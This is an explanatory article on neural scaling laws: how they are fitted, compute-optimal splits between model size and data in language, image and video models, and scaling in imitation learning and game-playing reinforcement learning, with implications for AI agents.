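# Scaling laws for reinforcement learning, robotics and generative modelling, and what they imply for AI agents

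## What is a scaling law, and how is one fitted?

In machine learning, a scaling law is a formula that relates a model's performance to its size, the amount of data it is trained on or the computing power used to train it. Researchers obtain one by training a series of small models, measuring how well each performs and fitting a curve to the results. A developer can then extend the curve to estimate how well a large model will perform before spending a great deal to train it. The best-known scaling laws describe language models, the systems behind chatbots, which learn by predicting text. Researchers have since looked for such laws in models of images and video, in programs that learn games by trial and error, and in robots.

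Some people also cite scaling laws as evidence that more computing power, more data and larger models will be enough to produce AI systems that work on their own for long stretches, without new breakthroughs. Whether the laws support that view depends on what they measure, and most of them measure prediction error.

### Parameters, data and compute

A neural network turns an input into an output using a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training gradually adjusts these numbers to improve the outputs. The number of parameters, N, is the model's size. For a language model, the amount of data, D, is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations in the training run.

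A rule of thumb ties the three together. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, put it to work in the first large study of how language models scale:

C ≈ 6ND

The six comes from counting operations for a single token. To make a prediction, the model uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations. A backward pass then works out how each parameter should change to improve the prediction, which takes about twice as many operations, 4N. Chinchilla, a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so the rule gives 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.4 × 10¹²), or about 5.9 × 10²³ operations. A machine that performs a million billion operations a second would need almost 19 years to do that many. The rule leaves out some smaller sources of computation,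 but Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, compared it with a detailed count for six model sizes and found the two within 10% of each other.

### Loss, and the part of it that stays

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is lower when it gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. The loss on one token is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, and the model's loss is the average over text it did not train on. A token given a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, one given 0.01 has a loss of 4.6, and one given 1 has a loss of 0.

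A model's loss on text cannot reach zero, though, because many sentences could continue in several ways. Similarly, no method of predicting a fair coin's tosses can achieve an expected loss below 0.69 per toss. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) therefore split the loss into an irreducible part, which they interpret as the randomness of the data, and a reducible part, which they interpret as the distance between the model's probabilities and the true ones. This interpretation assumes that a model of unlimited size, with unlimited data, would match the true probabilities exactly. Without that assumption, the split can still be used, but the irreducible loss is only the level at which the fitted curve flattens out.

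### The power law

The formula that Henighan and colleagues fitted is

L(x) = L∞ + (x₀/x)^α

Here L is the loss, L∞ is the irreducible loss, and x is the input the researcher varies, which can be parameters, data or compute. The constant x₀ sets the scale, and the exponent α sets how fast the reducible loss, L − L∞, falls as x grows. Because the relation is a power law, multiplying x by k divides the reducible loss by k^α, whatever the starting value of x.

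It also explains why scaling plots look the way they do. Moving L∞ to the left-hand side and taking logarithms gives

log(L − L∞) = α log x₀ − α log x

which is the equation of a straight line in log x, with slope −α. On log-log axes, where each step along either axis is a multiplication by ten, the reducible loss falls along that line. The total loss bends away from it and levels off at L∞.

The effect of a given slope is easy to misjudge. Halving the reducible loss takes k times as much compute, where k^α = 2, so k = 2^(1/α). That factor is 4 when α = 0.5, and 2²⁰, a little over a million, when α = 0.05. The table uses invented numbers to show the effect of such an increase on two imaginary model families. Both start at a loss of 2.50, of which 1.50 is irreducible.

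| Compute, as a multiple of the first run | Loss if α = 0.05 | Loss if α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| 4 | 2.43 | 2.00 |
| 100 | 2.29 | 1.60 |
| 10,000 | 2.13 | 1.51 |
| 1,048,576 | 2.00 | 1.50 |

Real language models lie between these two cases. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) puts the compute exponent of the reducible loss at about one sixth, if the developer divides the compute well between model size and data. At that rate, halving the reducible loss takes 64 times as much compute, and halving it twice takes about 4,100 times as much.

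An exponent is hard to interpret without knowing whether the fit included the irreducible loss, L∞. In the right-hand column of the table, the total loss falls from 2.50 to 1.60 over a hundredfold increase. A power law fitted to those two points without L∞ has an exponent of about 0.10, but the true exponent is 0.5. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) finds that leaving out L∞ can easily make an exponent fitted to real data look less than half its true size.

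### Fitting on small runs, testing on larger ones

To fit a law, a team trains models of several sizes on several amounts of data, records the final losses, and uses a computer to find the constants that bring the formula closest to those losses. The team leaves some larger runs out of the fit. If the curve fitted to the small runs also matches the larger ones, the team has some reason to extend it further. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, followed this design with very small models. They fitted on models of 4 to 34 million parameters, checked their choices on models of 67 to 134 million, and kept models of 268 million for the final test.

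Tuning mattered most. Every training run has settings that the researcher chooses beforehand, such as the learning rate, which controls how much the parameters change at each step. Lourie and colleagues saw no law when they tried 4 combinations of settings at each scale. They still could not estimate one reliably with 16, but they got a rough law with 64 and an accurate one with 256. The law describes the best loss that a model of a given size can reach, and a badly tuned model has a higher loss than that. Small models are the most sensitive to tuning. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random settings came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Poor tuning may therefore explain some earlier reports that small models follow no law.

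A well-fitted law becomes less certain the further it is extrapolated. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) shows that the effect of an error in the exponent grows with the logarithm of the distance from the fitted runs. Suppose the true exponent is 0.17 and the fit gives 0.16. At a thousand times the compute of the largest run, the forecast of the reducible loss is then about 7% too high. Lowering the reducible loss by that much takes 50% more compute at this exponent. Errors in the estimated floor add further uncertainty.

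No accepted theory guarantees that the fitted line continues beyond the measured range. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook, calls a scaling law a local empirical model because different ranges can have different slopes. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, surveyed more than 50 scaling studies, 45 of which used a power law, and found that most left out details needed to reproduce the fit.

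### How should a fixed budget be split?

Kaplan and colleagues trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion on up to 23 billion tokens of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The loss followed a power law in model size, data and compute when neither of the other two was a bottleneck. The exponents were 0.076 for model size, 0.095 for data and 0.050 for compute, so doubling the parameters lowered the loss by about 5%. They fitted no irreducible loss, so their exponents describe the total loss. They saw no sign of the loss levelling off, though they pointed out that it eventually had to.

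Their most influential result was about how to divide compute between model size and data. Since C ≈ 6ND, a developer with a fixed compute budget who doubles the model size must halve the data. The compute-optimal split is the one that gives the lowest loss for that budget. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the best amount of data only as C^0.27, so a developer with ten times the compute should train a model more than five times as large on less than twice the data. Developers followed this estimate when they built GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion. They trained both on about 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter.

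Hoffmann and colleagues reopened the question with more than 400 models of up to 16 billion parameters, and estimated the split in several ways. In one of them they fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of different sizes within each. Too small a model cannot absorb the data, and too large a model sees too little of it, so the loss plotted against size forms a valley whose lowest point marks the best size. In another they fitted a formula with a separate term for each shortage:

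L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss, the middle term is the loss added by finite model size, and the last term is the loss added by finite data. The N that minimises the total loss under the constraint 6ND = C grows as C^(β/(α+β)), which is close to the square root of C when α and β are nearly equal. All the estimated exponents were near one half, ranging from 0.46 to 0.50, so model size and data should grow together, at roughly 20 tokens per parameter.

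Chinchilla tested this forecast. It used about the same compute as Gopher, roughly 190 times the largest of the nine budgets, but had a quarter of the parameters and was trained on more than four times the data. It beat Gopher on every part of a large collection of test texts, and scored 67.6% to Gopher's 60.0% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. The forecast could have failed this test, although Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledged that it was only one comparison between two large runs, with nothing at intermediate scales.

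Small choices of method led Kaplan and colleagues to a different answer, which influenced the design of very expensive models for two years. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute most of the gap to Kaplan's team leaving out the parameters that encode the vocabulary, which make up a large share of a small model. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, rebuilt the older experiment and corrected it step by step. The exponent fell from about 0.85 to about 0.50 once they counted the last layer's computation, shortened the warm-up phase at the start of training and tuned the settings for each model size.

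Hoffmann and colleagues also made a mistake, stopping their search for the formula's constants too early. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) discovered this in *Chinchilla Scaling* after recovering the data from a published figure. The published constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, while the corrected ones imply about 20, in line with the other estimates. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the ratio stays at about 20 even if the reported model sizes were off by as much as 15%.

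It is less clear whether the same ratio is best at every scale. *Skaling* (2026) finds that the best number of tokens per parameter falls as compute grows, based on Farseer, a newer set of training runs. *Neural Scaling Universality* also uses the Farseer runs but finds that model size grows as the square root of compute, which would keep the ratio constant. The disagreement looks small within the range of the data but becomes large when the fits are extrapolated. At 2 × 10²⁵ operations, ten times beyond the runs, *Skaling* predicts 20 to 40 tokens per parameter, while a Chinchilla-type formula fitted to the same runs predicts about 380.

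Developers now deliberately depart from the compute-optimal split, which minimises the loss for a given training budget but does not account for the cost of running the model afterwards. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, a small model trained on far more data than the optimum is cheaper to use. Among 257 models surveyed in *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (2026), the median conventional model of 10 to 100 billion parameters had about 210 training tokens per parameter. For models of 1 to 10 billion parameters, the median was 1,040.

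### Ways of training

All the laws discussed so far concern pretraining, the first and broadest training stage, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of data. For a language model, the data are trillions of tokens of text and code. The model learns to predict each token from the ones before it, so the data need no human labels and the loss can be measured at every step. The resulting model can continue text and has wide knowledge, but it has not been specifically trained to be useful.

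Post-training, the later stages of training, adapts the pretrained model to tasks. A developer may train it further on examples of good answers, or reward it for solving problems. According to Wolfe's *RL Scaling Laws for LLMs*, post-training was once a finishing step for style and behaviour that used little compute, but it became a major use of compute with the arrival of reasoning models, which write out long workings before they answer.

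Reinforcement learning (RL) is training by trial and error. An agent, meaning a program that chooses actions, receives rewards for what it does, and training makes the actions that earned reward more likely. In a video game the reward can be points. For a language model it is often a verifiable reward, meaning one computed by an automatic check, such as running a unit test on a program or comparing an answer with a known one. In the common method that Wolfe describes, the model makes several attempts at the same problem, and training makes the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely. The agent doesn't need to be shown the right action, but it learns from its own attempts, so it learns nothing from a problem on which every attempt fails.

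The return is the total reward an agent collects in one attempt at a task. In chess, it might be 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, with no reward until the final move, so the agent must work out which of forty moves deserved credit. Return rises as an agent improves, whereas loss falls, and its units depend on the task. Return may also have a ceiling, since no agent can win more than 100% of its games. Some studies of RL in language models therefore fit a curve that saturates instead of a plain power law.

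Imitation learning trains a model to reproduce the recorded actions of people or other agents. For example, a person may steer a robot arm by remote control while a computer records the camera images and motor commands. The model then learns to predict the commands from the images. This is formally close to pretraining on text, and a researcher can measure a loss and fit a scaling law in the same way. But the recordings cover only situations the demonstrators encountered, so a robot that makes a mistake they never made has no example of how to recover.

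### From loss to what a model can do

Agentic capability is the ability to finish tasks that take many dependent steps without human help, such as finding and fixing a bug in a large program, then checking that nothing else has broken. Researchers measure it by success rate or by time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, at which an agent is predicted to succeed half the time. Neither measure is a loss. Pretraining loss scores one token at a time, always given the real preceding text, whereas an agent has to continue from its own earlier actions, including its errors.

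Kaplan and colleagues warned that smooth gains in loss "may hide seemingly qualitative changes in capability", and later evidence supports them. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) examined existing data on the relationship between pretraining loss and task performance, and found a close fit to a linear trend in only 39% of cases. Apparently harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend. Chinchilla had a lower loss than Gopher but did worse in four of the 57 MMLU subjects, including formal logic.

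Loss still carries information about a model's abilities. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) finds that a model's loss on test tasks follows from its training loss by a regular curve, across many model designs, and that the curve depends mainly on the training data. Averaging may partly explain why loss can be a poor guide to ability. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) observes that with scale some tasks improve, some stall and some get worse, while the average loss falls smoothly. A small neural network that took in the losses on individual tokens predicted accuracy on 66 tasks 44% better than the usual formula based on the average. Researchers therefore have to establish the link between loss and ability for each task, and a forecast of the average loss does not provide it.

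## Do images, video and recorded behaviour follow the same laws as text?

A language model predicts pieces of words, but the same kind of model can predict the colour of the next pixel or the next button press in a game. In 2020, Henighan and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether the scaling laws for text also hold for images, videos, captioned images and mathematics problems. In all four domains, the loss fell smoothly with model size and compute, following a power law plus an irreducible loss. Later studies have kept that general form but revised many of the numbers, especially the best split of compute between model size and data.

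### Four kinds of data, one kind of model

All the models were transformers, the neural network design behind most language models. Each learned to predict the next token in a sequence, so the team had to turn every kind of data into tokens. They shrank about 100 million web pictures to 8×8, 16×16 or 32×32 pixels and listed each pixel's red, green and blue values in turn, so a 32×32 picture became 3,072 tokens. They also used a separate network to compress 64×64 pictures into 256 or 1,024 tokens. They compressed about 100 hours of video in the same way, with 16 frames becoming 4,096 tokens. For captioned images, they joined the caption and picture tokens into one sequence. The mathematics problems came from a program that generates questions in areas such as algebra, calculus and probability, and only the answers counted towards the loss.

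The image, video and mathematics models ranged from about 12,000 parameters to 3.2 billion, although the team did not train the largest size in every domain. The models for captioned images ranged from about 100,000 parameters to 680 million. Every model trained for at least 250,000 steps, usually on about half a million tokens per step. By the rule C ≈ 6ND, a full run took about 10¹⁶ operations for the smallest models and 2.5 × 10²¹ for the largest.

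The table gives the fitted exponents. The two middle columns show how fast the loss falls as model size or compute grows, and the last column shows how fast the best model size grows with compute.

| Data | Loss against model size | Loss against compute | Best model size against compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text (from earlier work) | 0.070 | 0.048 | 0.73 |
| Pictures, 8×8 pixels | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.64 |
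| Pictures, 16×16 pixels | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.75 |
| Pictures, 32×32 pixels | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| Pictures, 64×64 pixels, as 256 codes | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.64 |
| Pictures, 64×64 pixels, as 1,024 codes | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.70 |
| Captioned pictures, caption first | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| Captioned pictures, picture first | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.72 |
| Video | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| Mathematics, harder than the training problems | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.69 |

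The much smaller exponents for text are not directly comparable with the others because they describe total loss rather than reducible loss. Even the GPT-3 results gave no usable estimate of the irreducible loss of text. Comparisons between image resolutions are safer. Halving the reducible loss takes about 38 times as much compute at 8×8 pixels and about 1,000 times at 32×32.

The team was surprised that the best model size, shown in the last column, grew roughly as C^0.7 for every type of data, much as Kaplan and colleagues had found for text. But Henighan and colleagues noticed that their fitted laws could not all hold forever. A limited amount of data puts a lower bound on the loss, however much compute is used. If the data grow only as C^0.3, the loss predicted from compute eventually falls below that bound, so at least one of the trends has to break before then. They suggested that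 the best balance between model size and data might change at larger scales.

### Loss as entropy plus divergence

Reading the irreducible loss as randomness and the reducible loss as the model's distance from the truth rests on an identity from information theory. If P is the true distribution of the data and Q is the model's, the expected loss is

E[−log Q(x)] = S(P) + D(P‖Q), where x is drawn from P

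S(P) is the entropy of the data, which is the loss of a predictor that uses the true probabilities. D(P‖Q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the extra loss from using Q in place of P. It is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The identity is exact, but treating the fitted constant L∞ as S(P) is an assumption.

The assumption passed a consistency check for small pictures. Henighan and colleagues estimated the entropy of an 8×8 picture at 602 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms) from the trend with compute, and at 599 nats from the trend with the amount of data. For 16×16 pictures, the two estimates were 2,023 and 2,013 nats. At 8×8, models with about a billion parameters came within a few nats of the estimated entropy, so they were nearly perfect models of pictures at that very low resolution.

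The same fits imply that getting within one nat per picture would take about 1.6 × 10²³ operations at 8×8 pixels, roughly a quarter of Chinchilla's training compute. It would take about 10³⁰ at 16×16 and about 10⁴⁶ at 32×32, the last of which no one could ever run. A useful image generator can be far less accurate than this, but the figures show that when a power law's exponent is small, even a large increase in compute brings little improvement.

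The team used captioned pictures to test whether a picture is worth a thousand words. They measured how much the loss on a caption fell when the model was given the picture, and divided this by the average loss per word. For their best models, a 32×32-pixel picture was worth two or three words.

Interpreting the constant term as the data's entropy works less well for mathematics. A problem determines its answer, so the answers have zero entropy, yet the fitted loss on harder problems levelled off at 0.14 nats per token when compute was the input and 0.28 when model size was. The constant therefore cannot be randomness in the data, but it may reflect what the models could not learn from easier problems.

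### Classification and harder mathematics

Scaling up an image model can keep improving its ability to classify pictures even when its generative loss is close to its floor. Henighan and colleagues tested this by adapting their 32×32 models to ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. They replaced each model's last layer with a classifier and trained the whole network further on the labelled pictures. The generative loss had begun to flatten in models of more than about 10 million parameters, but the classification loss and the error rate both kept falling as a power law in model size. Models trained only to classify, without first learning to predict pixels, overfitted and gained much less from size.

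This is less strange given how little of the loss depends on what a picture shows. Naming one of 1,000 classes takes at most 6.9 nats of information, while the estimated entropy of a 32×32 picture is 6,806 nats. Nearly all of the loss comes from predicting exact shades of colour, and the information that separates a dog from a wolf is about a thousandth of the total. A model can improve greatly on that thousandth while its average loss hardly moves. This helps the case for scaling, since a flat loss curve doesn't mean that a model has stopped learning anything useful. But the team could not have predicted the classification curve from the generative one, so they had to train the classifiers and measure it.

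The mathematics experiment tested how well models generalise beyond their training data. The team trained models on generated problems at difficulty levels 3 to 10 and tested them on levels 1 to 19. Larger models did better at every level, including those above 10, and performance declined smoothly as the problems got harder. But models of different sizes that had the same loss on the training problems did about equally well on the harder ones. Size therefore improved extrapolation only by improving performance on the kind of problems the models were trained on.

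This matters for agents because they often face situations that their training data did not cover. But the 2020 models had to answer directly, so the experiment doesn't show what a model can do when it writes out its reasoning first.

### What later image and video studies changed

The common exponent of 0.7 did not survive. Yan, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Generative Image Pretraining*, repeated the pixel experiment at Google DeepMind with the fixed-budget method that Hoffmann and colleagues had used for Chinchilla. At 32×32 pixels they found that the best model size grows more slowly than Henighan's team had estimated. They attribute the difference to the older study's use of losses from partway through long runs to stand in for the final losses of shorter runs. (In the case of text, later studies traced most of the equivalent error to other choices.)

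Yan and colleagues' models also needed far more data than text models, over 400 tokens per parameter compared with about 20, perhaps because a pixel carries much less meaning than a word. They checked their fit with a run that used five times the compute of their largest budget. The fit predicted a classification accuracy of 46.39%, and the model reached 46.41%.

Most image and video generators now use diffusion instead of predicting pixels one by one. In training, a program mixes a picture with random noise, and the network learns to predict the direction from the noise to the picture. To generate a picture, the network starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. The loss is the squared error of the predicted direction, and its minimum is the error that even the best possible predictor would make. Because this loss is not a negative log-probability, researchers can't read that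 minimum directly as the entropy of the data.

Diffusion models nevertheless follow the familiar scaling formula. In *Abra*, Chickering, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained text-to-image models of 60 million to 2 billion parameters at Luma AI, with compute budgets from 10¹⁹ to 10²² operations. They found that model size and data should grow at the same rate, at about 200 image tokens per parameter. Changing the fitting procedure moved this ratio by only about 17 tokens per parameter in either direction. At the same compute, training a model on twice the optimal ratio raised the loss by less than 0.5%, but training it on too little data raised it much more.

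Results for video are less settled. *Towards Precise Scaling Laws for Video Diffusion Transformers* (Yin, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) reports that the best model size grows with compute as C^0.41, so data should grow faster than model size. *Chimera* (Ge, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports exponents of 0.53 to 0.56 for video, which favour model size, and 0.48 to 0.52 for images. The two studies used different network designs. Yin and colleagues also tested only small models at low resolution, and warned that larger models at higher resolution might need a new fit.

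Tuning may also matter more than it does for text. When Yin's team kept the learning rate and the batch size (the amount of data per training step) fixed, two ways of estimating the exponent gave results that differed by 30%. When they adjusted both settings for every model, the difference fell to under 4%. They used the tuned law to predict the loss of a 720-million-parameter model to within 0.15%, at almost 100 times the largest compute budget they had used to find the best model size.

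The network's design also shifts the scaling curve. Ge and colleagues reached the same loss as a conventional video model with 7.3 times less compute, partly by activating only some of the parameters for each token. A fitted law therefore describes one family of models, and a better design can reduce loss as much as a large increase in compute.

It also describes one measure of success. Chickering and colleagues fitted separate laws to several scores for image quality. They found that a growing budget should go mostly to data if the score is FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real pictures, but mostly to model size if it is CLIPScore, which measures how well a picture matches its caption. Their models were best at classification with far fewer tokens per parameter than they needed for generation, and Yan's team also found that generation needs more data than classification.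 A developer who minimises the loss may therefore not get the best model for either purpose.

### Predicting actions

Recorded behaviour is a sequence too. A recording of someone playing a video game alternates between what was on the screen and which buttons the player pressed, and a model can learn to predict each press from everything before it. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that a policy, the rule by which an agent chooses its actions, can also be seen as a model of the probability of each action, given the history and the task. To turn such a model into an agent, a programmer only has to pick an action according to the predicted probabilities, carry it out, and feed the result back into the model.

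DeepMind's Gato model applied the idea to 604 tasks at once. In *A Generalist Agent*, Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) converted all the data into one stream of tokens. Text became pieces of words, images became patches of 16×16 pixels, and button presses became whole numbers. They sorted continuous quantities, such as the force at a robot's joint, into 1,024 bins, each with its own token. A single transformer with 1.2 billion parameters learned to predict the text and the actions. It received the images and other observations as input, but they did not count towards the loss.

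Gato is usually given a recorded demonstration of the task first. A program adds the current observation to it, the model generates the tokens of an action one at a time, and the program turns them back into a button press or a motor command. The environment then produces a new observation, and the cycle repeats. On more than 450 of the 604 tasks, Gato got at least halfway from the score of a random policy to that of the expert it had learned from.

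Those experts were mostly other programs. For the simulated tasks, Reed and colleagues recorded specialist agents trained by reinforcement learning and kept only the attempts that scored at least 80% of the expert's return. Gato showed that one network can hold hundreds of skills, but it did not discover them itself.

Gato is weaker evidence for a scaling law than its reputation suggests. Reed and colleagues compared models of 79 million, 364 million and 1.18 billion parameters, and the larger ones performed better after training on the same number of tokens. They did not fit an exponent, and three sizes would hardly have been enough to estimate one. They kept Gato small so that it could control a real robot in real time.

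Gato's results on new tasks were mixed. Its training data never showed a blue block being stacked on a green one, but after 500 demonstrations it succeeded in 60% of attempts, compared with 0.5% for a model trained from scratch. Its broad training gave no benefit on the Atari game Boxing when that game was left out of the training data.

*From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents* (2024) describes a later agent in the same line, built from a model that could already interpret text and images. The agent learned to handle objects, navigate, play games and operate software, and it picked up objects in unfamiliar simulated rooms with 83% success. But its developers found that training on demonstrations alone rarely made it robust to its own mistakes, because the demonstrations were not varied enough.

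### Why the exponents differ for behaviour

*Scaling Laws for Pre-training Agents and World Models* (Pearce, Rashid and colleagues at Microsoft, 2024) reports the scaling exponents that were missing for Gato. The researchers used 8.6 years of recorded human play from *Bleeding Edge*, a fast four-against-four combat game. They trained some models to imitate the players and others as world models, which predict the next image on the screen from earlier images and actions. A world model doesn't act by itself, but an agent can use it to plan or practise.

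Both tasks produced power laws, with very different advice about how to spend compute:

| What the model predicts | How it receives each image | Exponent for model size | Exponent for data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next image | 256 tokens | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Next image | 540 tokens | 0.62 | 0.37 |
| Next action | 540 tokens | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Next action | One continuous vector | 0.66 | 0.34 |

The tokenizer, which turns each image into tokens, explains the difference between the two world models. Using 540 tokens per image instead of 256 compresses the image less, which makes each token easier to predict and means that more of any extra compute should go to model size. Pearce and colleagues could not derive this from theory, but they saw the same trend in recordings of a robot arm and in text. For text, the exponent for model size was 0.66 with single characters as tokens and 0.44 with GPT-2's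 more compressed tokens.

The change from images to actions depends more on how much the model learns from each example. With 540 tokens per image and 16 per action, a world model receives feedback on 97% of the tokens and an imitation model on 3%. Actions are also vaguer targets than patches of an image, since a player may run straight ahead to chase an enemy, to escape one or to cross the map. To check this explanation, the team trained tiny models on Shakespeare. They first scored the models on only one character in 16, and then only on predicting which of two broad groups that character belonged to. The exponent for model size fell from 0.63 to 0.15.

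The architecture explains the result in the last row. A small network condenses each image into one vector, so the transformer processes one input per action instead of 556. With the same number of parameters, the model therefore does far less computation per decision and reaches its limit sooner, so larger models make better use of a growing compute budget.

Part of the gap between the two imitation models comes from how the numbers were fitted. Pearce and colleagues could not use their preferred method for the 0.32, because the models had not trained for long enough to level off. The alternative method gives 0.47 instead of 0.66 for the last row. They tested their world-model forecast more strongly, by training a model with 894 million parameters on ten times the compute of the fitted runs. Its best size and amount of data agreed well with the forecast.

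### Does a lower loss mean better play?

Pearce and colleagues measured how well their models predicted the players' actions, but not how well the models played. Tuyls, Madeka and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning in Single-Agent Games*, had already measured both. They trained models to imitate expert programs in eight Atari games and in NetHack, a 1987 game in which the player explores a dungeon that is different every time. The player sees only part of NetHack's state, and a game can last for thousands of steps. The NetHack expert was AutoAscend, a program that follows hand-written rules, and the team collected about 55 billion examples of its moves.

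The loss followed a power law plus a constant in every game. The return R also rose smoothly with compute C, according to

R = 1 / (aC^γ + b)

where γ is negative. As C grows, the first term in the denominator shrinks and the return approaches a ceiling of 1/b. When Pearce's team reanalysed the results of several of these games, the correlation between loss and return was stronger than −0.94 in each. For an imitation model with plenty of data, then, loss can be a good guide to performance. These were simple environments with a consistent, skilled demonstrator and frequent rewards, however, and Tuyls and colleagues did not claim that the relation would hold where rewards are rare.

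For 40 billion examples from NetHack, the optimal model size was 138 million parameters under the scaling law for loss, but 32 million under the law for return. Tuyls and colleagues trained both models. The larger model's loss matched the forecast almost exactly, and the smaller model's return was slightly higher than forecast.

Their best agent scored 7,784 points playing NetHack's monk character, compared with 4,504 for the best earlier agent trained only on recordings. Scaling produced this large gain without any new method. But AutoAscend averages about 17,000 points and human players about 127,000, and the fitted curve levelled off well below AutoAscend's score. A likely reason is that the models lacked information, which more compute cannot supply. AutoAscend keeps track of much earlier events and of everything the character carries, and the loss fell when the team gave their models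 a longer history and a list of the character's possessions.

In the Atari games, where the screen shows nearly everything, the agents' scores rose to their expert's average and then levelled off. An agent trained only by imitation needs a better expert to score higher. Reinforcement learning does not have this limit, because the reward comes from the game rather than a recording. In NetHack, an agent trained first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning scored 10,588.

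## Does game-playing reinforcement learning scale predictably?

An agent trained with reinforcement learning can surpass its demonstrator, but its progress is harder to forecast. An imitation model's loss falls smoothly as compute grows, whereas an RL agent's return can stay flat for much of its training and then double, which a curve fitted to the flat part would not predict. Researchers have therefore used other measures, such as the compute needed to reach a given skill level or the share of games an agent wins. On these measures, performance follows power laws in most of the games studied, although larger networks play worse in a few.

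### Why return rises unevenly

Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, illustrate the problem with StarPilot, a side-scrolling shooting game. The agent earns 1 point for each enemy it destroys and 10 more for reaching the end of the level. It needs some skill at aiming and dodging to average 5 or 10 points, but not much more skill to average 15 or 20. The return therefore rises sharply at that stage of training, even if the agent's skill is growing at a steady rate.

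An agent can also improve without its score rising, because the game's designer decides which events earn points and the agent may be getting better at something that does not earn any yet. A language model's loss does not have such gaps, because the model gets feedback on every token.

### Compute as a measure of skill

Hilton and colleagues' solution was to measure an agent's skill by the compute needed to match it. They train a family of models in the same way, varying only model size and training compute. An agent's intrinsic performance is the least compute with which a model of any size in the family reaches the same return.

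The table gives an invented example with three model sizes. The middle columns show the compute, in units of 10¹⁵ operations, that each model takes to reach a given return.

| Return | Small model | Medium model | Large model | Intrinsic performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| 10 | 4 | 5 | 9 | 4 |
| 20 | 9 | 6 | 10 | 6 |
| 25 | never | 40 | 24 | 24 |

The return doubles between the second and third rows, but intrinsic performance rises only from 4 to 6 because those ten points take little extra compute. The next five points quadruple intrinsic performance. A large model that used 10 units of compute to reach a return of 20 has an intrinsic performance of only 6, so it was too large for that budget.

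Hilton and colleagues found that intrinsic performance, I, depends on model size and experience according to

I^(−β) = (N_c/N)^(α_N) + (E_c/E)^(α_E)

N is the number of parameters and E is the number of interactions with the environment, each consisting of one observation and one action. The other symbols are positive constants. I grows as a power of N when experience is unlimited, because the last term vanishes, and as a power of E when model size is unlimited. Kaplan and colleagues had used almost the same formula for language models, with loss on the left-hand side.

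Some of this is true by definition. The best intrinsic performance for a budget always equals the budget, so plotting one against the other must give a straight line. The formula's substantive prediction is about models that are too small or too large for their budget. Hilton and colleagues tested it against learning curves from models of many sizes, and it fitted closely once they excluded the start of training.

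The best model size follows from the formula. Training compute C is proportional to N × E, and minimising the right-hand side for a fixed C gives

N ∝ C^(α_E/(α_N + α_E))

For the easy version of StarPilot, α_N is 0.318 and α_E is 0.604, so the best model size grows as C^0.65.

### Small models and a great deal of practice

The team trained agents on three games from Procgen, a collection of games with randomly generated levels, and gave each agent 200 million interactions. They also used a one-on-one version of the battle game Dota 2, with 13.6 to 82.6 billion interactions. The last column below applies their fitted equations to a budget of 8.6 × 10¹⁶ operations. For text, it uses the law from Hoffmann and colleagues, who tested it only at much larger budgets.

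| Task | Best model size against compute (exponent) | Best model size at 8.6 × 10¹⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| CoinRun, easy | 0.46 | 190,000 |
| CoinRun, hard | 0.43 | 350,000 |
| StarPilot, easy | 0.65 | 690,000 |
| StarPilot, hard | 0.54 | 400,000 |
| FruitBot, easy | 0.40 | 140,000 |
| FruitBot, hard | 0.42 | 360,000 |
| Dota 2, one against one | 0.76 | 140,000 |
| Text | 0.50 | 27,000,000 |

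The exponents cover about the same range as those for generative models. Hilton and colleagues warn against taking them literally, partly because they were measured partway through long runs instead of by training separately for each budget. Hoffmann and colleagues' work on language models suggested that this shortcut can distort the exponent, and Hilton and colleagues thought careful measurement might give about 0.5 everywhere. At this budget, the best game-playing networks are between 40 and 190 times smaller than the best language model, a difference too large to be explained by how the measurements were made. They therefore use far more of their compute on experience.

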